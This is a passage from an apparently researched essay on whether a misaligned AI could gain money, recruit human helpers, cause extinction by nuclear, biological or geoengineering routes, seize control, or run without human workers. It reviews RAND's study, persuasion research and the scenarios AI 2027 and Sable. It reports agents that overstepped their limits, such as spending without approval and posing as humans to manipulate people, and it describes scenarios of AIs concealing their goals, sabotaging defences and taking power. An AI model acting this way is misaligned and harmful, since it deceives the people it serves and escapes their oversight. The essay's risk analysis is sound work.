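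Another test of real work suggests similar limits. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an impressive 65% of the available marks on average, but an employer would still have to pay someone to finish the work.

Competition may be a more lasting problem than quality. Once a model can do a job for $50 of computing, clients can buy its services from the developer and have no reason to pay a stranger $600. Mazeika and colleagues defined a measure of this called autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when clients choose the cheapest acceptable worker for each one. A rogue AI's honest income would shrink as AI got better at the work, unless the rogue was much more capable than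 the models on sale. It would not face this competition from reputable companies in fraud and theft, which is a reason to take METR's emphasis on crime seriously.

### Running a shop and receiving gifts

A few agents have handled real money over longer periods. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told people that it would deliver goods in person. Later versions did better with newer models and more support, although *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded one in their office to give away most of its stock.

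An AI can also get money without working for it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following on social media. Fans later gave it cryptocurrency that was worth millions of dollars at its peak. Andy Ayrey, who had created the bot, looked after its money. An AI would find it hard to plan for a windfall like this, but one with many copies could try many unlikely schemes and would need only a few to succeed.

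### Hiring someone for an errand

The easiest way for an AI with money to get physical work done is to pay people to do it. The shop in Anthropic's office depended on Andon Labs employees, whom the model could ask to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for errands. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found that many of the jobs were publicity for AI companies, so the site was better evidence that people were willing to work for agents than that agents had much use for them yet.

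People sometimes help AI agents without being paid. In June 2025 the agents in AI Village, a public experiment in which several models share a group chat and a set of computers, organised a story reading in a San Francisco park. A volunteer hosted it and 23 people came.

Agents can also spend their users' money. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through his grocery account and had them delivered, for a total of $31, without asking for his approval, which he would have refused. The agent was trying to be useful, but a misaligned agent with the same access could take small sums from each of its users until they noticed the charges.

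None of these people had to be deceived about anything important. But agents can also deceive people by posing as humans. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and made some of their edits under a near-copy of an administrator's name. In another incident, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people, which nobody had authorised.

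To hire someone for an errand, an employer needs only a plausible request and a way to pay. Much of what Karnofsky's AIs ask of their human allies, such as renting a building, is this kind of work. But a worker who becomes suspicious can stop, keep the money and call the police. An AI agent that needs a licence, a signature or access to a guarded site also has to find somebody with much more to lose than a courier.

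### Winning someone's loyalty

An AI would have to change what people believed or cared about to get them to take large risks for it. Controlled experiments show that AI can change opinions, often about as much as skilled people can or somewhat more.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned a bonus for success. Both tried to steer people taking a quiz towards particular answers, some of them wrong. The quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, went along with the AI 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time.

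In the largest study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved people's agreement with a position by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. The researchers achieved this mainly by training models to persuade and having them pack their messages with factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

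People are harder to persuade on questions they already feel strongly about. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested political conversations with AI before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This shift was small, but several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

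Some of these changes last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The AI had the advantage of arguing for the truth. In Hackenburg's study, somewhat less than half of the effect remained after a month.

These figures do not measure the chance of recruiting an accomplice. Participants risked nothing by moving 10 points on a scale of agreement, and they had already agreed to listen. No ethical experiment could ask people to commit a serious crime for a chatbot, so nobody has measured how often they would. But an AI could find accomplices even if its average effect on people were small. If one person in 100,000 would do almost anything an AI asked, a chatbot with a hundred million users would have a thousand such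 people among them, though it would have to find them without alarming any of the others.

Some evidence suggests that people become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. This is the nearest thing so far to people rallying to keep an AI running, and it happened without any planning by the model. Users showed their loyalty through complaints, petitions and cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

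## 2025: RAND tests the routes to extinction

Researchers could test whether an AI can copy itself, earn money or persuade people, but nobody can test a weapon that might kill everyone. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical study of whether an AI that tried to kill every human being could succeed. Like Karnofsky, they left aside whether it would try.

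### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The three researchers, who were sceptical about AI doom, tried to disprove the hypothesis by finding one convincing scenario.

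The RAND researchers used "extinction" to mean the death of everyone. The collapse of society did not count, and neither did a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Under this very demanding standard, a disaster that left 5,000 people alive out of 8.2 billion, or about one in 1.6 million, would not count as extinction.

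The team chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as threats to humanity's existence. For climate change, they looked at malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet. They worked out what it would take for each threat to kill everyone, then asked how an AI could bring that about and what obstacles it would face. They did not estimate probabilities because they doubted that such forecasts help governments reduce the risk.

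A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* had recommended exploratory engineering much like this, but few people had done it in detail. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), writers who worry about a sudden loss of control focus on preventing superintelligence or giving it the right goals, and spend less effort on concrete scenarios.

The method is better at finding obstacles than at showing that no route exists. If three researchers cannot find a way for an AI to kill everyone, there may be no way, or they may have missed one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since almost any scenario about future technology leaves room for doubt.

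### Nuclear weapons

The nine nuclear-armed countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them. The RAND team thought that even if an AI launched them all, the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. If each warhead destroyed 100 square kilometres, all of them would destroy less than 1% of the Earth's land. Vermeer added that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

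In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any target. The team concluded that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs but left many small animals alive.

Scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be, largely because nobody knows how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but much more likely if the arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. The world's stockpile peaked in the 1980s at about 70,000 warheads, roughly six times the present number, which is less than one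 order of magnitude larger.

The RAND team therefore found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways they considered in which an AI might still cause a nuclear war. A government might deliberately include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive leaders, either with propaganda that made a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the relevant systems when safeguards were weak.

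The team thought that strict safeguards in command systems would, for now, prevent an AI from causing a nuclear launch. They warned that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorized access, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an AI could influence that decision without making it, for instance by analysing the warning data that a president sees. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research, warns that using AI in command and early-warning systems could lead to automation errors, manipulation by adversaries and weaker human oversight. It also notes that researchers have no probability estimates for these risks and no agreed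 signs that would show the danger is growing.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

Petrov's judgement was sound partly because surprise attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a warning system would always detect one but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false. A better system could therefore increase the danger if it led officers to stop doubting its alarms.

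Language models have also behaved unpredictably when researchers had them run imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated crises and found that all of them escalated conflicts, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Because nobody can die in a simulation, these results are weak evidence of how a model would advise a real government, but they are a good reason not to rely on that advice.

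### Pathogens

The team took engineered pathogens more seriously. Vermeer calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. But the team thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world.

If the deaths in Vermeer's calculation were spread evenly, the 800,000 survivors would include 1,000 people in a city of 10 million and five in a town of 50,000. Many survivors would struggle to find food or one another. Communities that the disease never reached would give the species a better chance of surviving, however lethal the infection was.

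The main obstacle is that such communities would cut themselves off once they heard what was happening. About a fifth of the people of Western Samoa died in the 1918 pandemic. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships, and nobody there died of the disease. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to find every group that isolated itself and kill its members some other way, while the people who kept its data centres running were also dying.

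The RAND team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out. They said an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do the physical work. In their account of a possible attack, people were still in charge.

In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a biological reason to doubt that a virus could kill everyone. Natural viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. This explains why no natural plague has come close to killing everyone, but it is only a tendency, and it offers less reassurance about a designed virus.

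AI has made the design work easier. Walsh mentions a group at Stanford University that used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses, which infect bacteria rather than people. This is good evidence that AI can help design a working virus, but it falls far short of showing that AI could design one able to kill everyone.

### What laboratory work still demands of people

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts on a written test of solving problems in virology laboratories. That year, three leading developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing them, they could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. But a model that does well on a written test may be much less useful to someone doing laboratory work.

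The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with some safety filters turned off, while the others had only the internet. Neither group received instructions on how to do the work.

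Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate from 6.6% to a quarter of that, or raising it 2.6-fold to about 17%. The people with AI tended to get further through the tasks. When the researchers combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around this estimate also included no benefit.

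In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models had often given participants bad advice. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found this by reading the participants' conversations with the models. This explanation of the result is less comforting than the one many people had accepted, that laboratory work depends on practical skill no text can teach. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people had made the right choices before starting the practical work, but the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

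According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. But most people in the 2025 trial failed at the practical stage even with a workable plan, and better advice may not fix that.

The trial is also only partly relevant to the supercomputer scenario, because an AI with money would not have to rely on a novice. It could try to hire an experienced biologist, who would be much better at the work but also much more likely to realise its purpose.

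For now, most official concern is about people misusing AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more harmful but might also have led to better vaccines. In April, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), another RAND report set out nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons.

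Laboratory accidents may also be a growing problem. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety systems. An accident could kill a great many people, but nobody would be trying to kill the survivors.

It is hard to say how the overall biological risk has changed, because companies measure it differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that their methods, their reporting and the baselines they compare against all vary. One company's finding that its model gives little help may not mean the same as another's.

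### Geoengineering

The RAND team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI made it worse, because people would move to places that were still habitable, if necessary to the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet too hot for humans.

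This was the only route that the team called "a true extinction threat". No community could escape it by closing its harbours, and the heat would last for many generations. The team described it as only a potential refutation of their hypothesis because they could not see how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

Three hundred million tonnes of gas is less than the mass of plastic that the world makes each year, but plastic comes from thousands of factories that nobody has to hide. A chemical plant that produced a million tonnes a year would need 300 years to make that much gas. An AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose and effects from inspectors, suppliers and neighbours.

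Atmospheric monitoring has already detected a much smaller release. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The amount in the RAND scenario is more than 20,000 times larger. Monitoring stations cannot detect gas in storage, so governments would also have to track the factories.

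Geoengineering has attracted much less attention than the other two routes. In September 2026, Axios listed ways that experts feared AI might cause a catastrophe, including weapons, cyberattacks and the concentration of power, but not geoengineering. This neglect is understandable because the scenario needs years of undetected industrial production. It would be far easier for an AI that already ran most of the world's chemical industry, but such an AI would have a great deal of power over people even without geoengineering.

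### Four capabilities and the signs to watch for

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to threaten extinction by any of these routes, and that the attempt would fail without all of them:

- **The objective of causing extinction.** None of the three scenarios would kill everyone by accident, because each would require a long series of deliberate steps.
- **Control of key physical systems.** Depending on the route, these might be weapons, robots or chemical plants.
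- **The ability to persuade or deceive people.** The AI would need people's help, and would have to avoid discovery until it was too late to stop it.
- **The ability to keep running without human workers.** Some survivors would remain after society collapsed, and the AI would have to go on killing them.

The last three requirements largely match the links described earlier: physical means of harm, helpers, and upkeep without people. The first, that the AI aims to cause extinction, is a stronger assumption than most writers make, since neither Yudkowsky's AI nor Bostrom's needs extinction as its final goal. It could still apply to an AI that pursued extinction as a step towards another goal, but it doesn't cover one that destroyed people's habitat without aiming to kill them. That fourth route would need far more industry than any AI controls today.

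The requirements also suggest what governments should watch for. The clearest warning on the nuclear route would be a government giving AI a part in launch decisions. On the biological route, it would be robots that could do general laboratory work, and on the third route, AI systems that could run large-scale chemical production. An AI that could maintain its own power and hardware would be a warning on all three.

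Some of these signs have started to appear. Vermeer noted that developers were building more autonomous systems and had already observed AI capable of scheming and deception. He thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The agents that invented human identities during a security test in 2026 were a modest example of the third capability.

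An objective of killing everyone would be the hardest sign to detect, since an AI that had one would have every reason to hide it. Signs that don't depend on knowing an AI's goals would therefore be useful. Moon later worked with Geist, Meyer and colleagues on *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

Vermeer called the three scenarios "immensely challenging to carry out", but wrote that it was not absurd to say AI could one day kill us all. The team found serious obstacles on every route but did not show that any of these obstacles was permanent. They also pointed out that an attacker could combine the routes, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

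Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These measures would be useful whether the danger came from an AI or from people. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

### The reply that control comes first

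The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to humanity, responded a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND had considered. Its main complaint was that RAND had misunderstood how conquest works. It argued that people who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make resistance seem hopeless, and seldom by killing everyone in the territory they want.

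The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. In the same way, an AI might need to kill only a small number of people to take control of the rest. It could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the comments below the article, a defender of this view wrote that the AI would have billions of years.

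The later history of the occupation supports the claim that control makes killing easier. The occupiers relied on Dutch population registers and the help of Dutch police to murder about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. Vermeer's isolated communities could avoid a disease, but they would have much less chance of escaping a ruler who could search for them for decades.

The beginning of the occupation supports the argument less well. By the time the bombers reached Rotterdam, a German army had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch government believed that other cities would be next. A few deaths were enough because a large force backed the threat. An AI on a supercomputer has no army, and the Observatory did not describe how it would get one. The Observatory suggested that the AI could manipulate the media, steal money and hire people. That would be a start,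 but the abilities shown in tests so far fall far short of what conquering a country would require.

Readers of the article raised similar doubts. One asked for a concrete example of a strategy that would work. Another thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since the RAND team had deliberately limited their study to ways of causing extinction.

The second reader is right about the findings themselves. The reply doesn't show that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, or that producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would be easy. But it does weaken the reassurance people might take from those findings. The obstacles RAND identified are mostly the size of the task, scattered populations, the human response and the time an attack would take. An AI that already ruled the world could overcome all of these, because it could use people's own institutions against them and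 would have no need to hurry.

The Observatory has therefore changed the question to whether an AI could take control, which needs its own evidence. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. RAND also treats this as a separate subject, and in July 2025 it published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

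### If the outcome is not extinction

Many of the obstacles to extinction do not apply to lesser disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a catastrophe into stages: something dangerous happens, it has serious effects, the effects spread, and people fail to stop them. Extinction also requires survival and recovery to fail everywhere. Evidence about the early stages is of little use in judging this last one.

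| Route | Extinction | Mass casualties | Disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | RAND found no plausible way | One mistaken launch could be enough | A threat to launch might force governments to obey |
| Pathogens | RAND could not rule it out | No need to reach isolated communities | Could weaken governments, but would also kill workers the AI needs |
| Geoengineering | A true threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Less warming would be enough | Too slow and indiscriminate to be much use |

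An AI would need to meet far fewer of RAND's requirements to cause mass casualties than to cause extinction. It would not have to survive the disaster, since it would not need to hunt down the survivors. It might not need a harmful goal either. Millions of people could die if an early-warning system misidentified sunlight as missiles and an officer trusted the warning. If Xia and colleagues are right about famine, a nuclear war could kill more than half of humanity without meeting RAND's standard for extinction.

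The biological route changes in a similar way. A pathogen that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about 82 million people, more than most estimates of the deaths in the Second World War, but leave more than 8 billion alive. The attacker could be a human group using AI for advice, the case most safeguards try to prevent. People would still have to do the laboratory work, but much less of it than if the attack had to reach everyone.

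Disempowering humanity has different requirements from causing its extinction, and mass killing may even get in the way. A nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories, so an AI that wanted lasting control would have more use for nuclear weapons as a threat. Credibly threatening one launch might get more from a government than carrying it out, though governments have long experience of nuclear threats and do not usually surrender to them.

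A misaligned AI might not need weapons if people gradually handed power to it. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as permanent disempowerment only once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. None of RAND's four obstacles would interrupt such a handover, because nobody has to die. The main protection would be for people to keep the right to overrule an AI, and to keep another way to run whatever it controls if they switch it off.

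## 2025 to 2026: whether AI could do without human workers

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because power stations need operators and fuel, and people make the replacement parts. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a LessWrong post about "transformative AI", calls such an attack suicide. This dependence on human workers is why Roko thought automating the economy would be the hard part.

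*AI alignment*, another LessWrong post, argues that an AI that wanted to survive would attack only once it had robots to replace miners, lorry drivers, electricians and chip-factory workers. It adds that building a whole economy to get rid of people would be expensive and risky. But the AI might not have to pay for it, because companies already want to automate this work to make money.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates were behind Karnofsky's count of AI copies, defined the condition in a way that people can forecast. Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she called an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the robots, power stations and chip factories as well as the AIs, so a brilliant AI would not qualify if it still relied on people for maintenance. Cotra thought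 AIs might rule the world before they became self-sufficient, with people still doing physical work for them.

### What a data centre needs from people

Thousands of people may build a large data centre, but one or two hundred are often enough to run it, including electricians, cooling engineers, guards and the technicians who replace broken hardware. Many more people work outside the site, including more than half a million at American utilities. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised debates about AI and office jobs for overlooking the skilled workers who keep power and water flowing.

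If all these people stopped work at once, most of the grid would probably lose power within days, because fuel would run short and nobody would be balancing supply with demand. An AI with its own power supply could keep running for longer. The table gives typical figures for some of the equipment it would depend on.

| Equipment | How long it typically lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Diesel stored for backup generators | One or two days |
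| Gas turbine running continuously | About three years between major inspections |
| AI chips and servers | Companies write them off over five or six years |
| Batteries and solar inverters | 10–15 years |
| Solar panels | 25–30 years |

Many chips would outlast the accounting period. In 2024 Meta reported that, over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and about half would still work after seven years. The true rate was probably lower, because restarting a machine clears some faults. Meta's software also handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed much work from an engineer. Without human help, an AI would therefore probably run out of electricity long before it ran out of working chips.

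Some people doubt that an AI would need much of an economy. They imagine that everyone has died and one highly capable AI has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and each haul lets another copy of the AI run. At the 43 watts per worker calculated earlier for Colossus 2, one megawatt would run about 23,000 copies. This scenario weakens the claim that killing everyone must be suicide for the AI, since scavenging might keep a small group of copies running for years. But the robots would have to dismantle, wire and repair unfamiliar equipment without human help, and the copies would eventually need newly made chips.

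### What a chip factory needs from people

Making advanced chips is much harder than keeping old ones running. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, employs more than 80,000 people. Its best factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. Manufacturers melt the silicon for chips in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane stopped production there for about two weeks in 2024.

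Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in workers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discussed what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

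TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona shows some of the difficulty of transferring this knowledge. In 2023 the company postponed production there by a year, saying it could not find enough local workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory was making chips within about four years of the start of construction, much sooner than Lee's "decades", but an AI that had killed the technicians would have nobody to teach it these skills.

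Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI systems on this kind of work long before then, because automating it would be profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies are reasonable, though the second is weaker if the AI's mistakes ruin machines that nobody else can replace.

Lee also expected the remaining human tasks to be scattered around the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the rest. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and wished that someone would map the whole supply chain and count them properly. Even if an AI still needed human workers, it might be able to bribe or threaten them all if there were only a few thousand.

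Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a less than 10% chance that it arrives within twenty and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested three milestones along the way. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least some output without people. Farming has not reached it, because machines such as combine harvesters still need farmers, even though yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machinery. An industry reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if people left, as has already happened in chess. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy. She expects AI production, which includes mines, chip factories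 and power stations, to get there later because it needs large numbers of robots or other machines that AIs can operate.

### Three accounts from 2025

Three well-known works from 2025 treat AI's dependence on human workers very differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April, is a month-by-month scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the "race" ending, one of two, the leading American company keeps using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. At the end of 2027, a more capable successor could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead.

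In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 to build weapons. The AI manages the construction, instructing human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The Chinese and American AIs then agree to share control through a joint successor. It waits until 2030, when it no longer needs people, and then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that a misaligned AI could move against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

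Yudkowsky and Soares reverse part of this order in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, secretly releases a virus that causes cancer, then offers treatments that take enormous amounts of computing to design. People have to keep expanding the AI's computing power to stay alive, as I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* explains. Six months later, a tenth of humanity has died. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Sable later develops molecular machines and fusion reactors, and waste heat from its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

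*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a risk that involves no attack. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they could not run without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over the work, generates most of the tax revenue and fights the wars, those reasons weaken even if everyone can still vote. Companies that rely on AI would also have the money to lobby for laws that suit them, which would make the process harder to reverse.

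| Work | Who does the physical work at first | How robots replace them | When people lose control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Well-paid workers taking instructions from AI | An arms race pays for the factories | Around the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Workers who need the AI's cancer treatments | Deaths create demand for robots | During the epidemic |
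| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Ordinary employees | Companies and governments automate to compete | Bit by bit, with no clear date |

In all three, people build the machines that make them unnecessary. The first two need an AI that hides its intentions for years. *Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to dismiss on technical grounds because it doesn't require such deception, but it gives less reason to expect that everyone would die.

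In the Sable story, replacing lost workers fast enough would be difficult. The world's labour force is about 3.7 billion people, so losing a tenth of it would leave around 370 million jobs to fill. Even if factories made 15 million humanoid robots a year, far more than they can now, filling those jobs would take about 25 years. Sable could concentrate on the few industries it needed most, but the epidemic would be killing skilled workers there too.

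### Revisions and criticisms

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) corrected news reports that had exaggerated the change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also recorded a clearly wrong prediction, that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort. If the same pace applied to the rest of the scenario, the attack would move from mid-2030 to between early 2031 and late 2032. That assumption is very uncertain, because the comparison mostly covers software, computing and revenue, while the years from 2028 onwards depend on factories.

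The same team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo regards it as a proposal, not a prediction.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the most detailed criticism of the race ending. He objected that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install filters and sensors in people's buildings. He also expected software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the faults in their code before releasing it, and he suggested that AIs working for individual users could help them resist manipulation.

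These defences could deter an attack without being perfect. Suppose an AI already has 95% of what it would have after eliminating people, and would lose all of it if an attack failed. Attacking would then make sense only if the AI were more than 95% sure of success. Buterin therefore thought that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI. The deterrent is weaker if the AI expects people to shut it down later, because peace is then worth much less to it.

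Kokotajlo (2025) answered in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal, so the defenders have no trustworthy AI. In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski added that the conspiring AIs would design the defences themselves and could deliberately do it badly. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, thought a company could catch them by asking human experts for the best ideas and checking whether its AI had missed any. Kokotajlo doubted that a few suspicious omissions would persuade enough people to act.

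They also disagreed about how much a small lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that loyal AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson replied that six months is not much if a takeover has to wait years for physical infrastructure. In that case, the leading AI's dependence on workers helps the defenders by giving rivals time to catch up. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, but he still thought people would lose.

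Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly attacked the argument around the Sable story. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed". 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several longer critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as only one illustration, but if the story fails, they need another reason to believe that an AI would solve the problem of upkeep.

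Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could make AIs that reliably do what their users want, because people could ask such AIs for honest advice on how to keep their influence. Kulveit compared such answers to a shell game. People respond to worries about the economy by saying that governments will protect them, and to worries about governments by pointing to voters or the culture, without showing that any of these would stay under human control. Greenblatt's objection is strong where people still own the AIs and can afford good advice, but weaker for people who have neither property nor a job.

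### How quickly could robots multiply?

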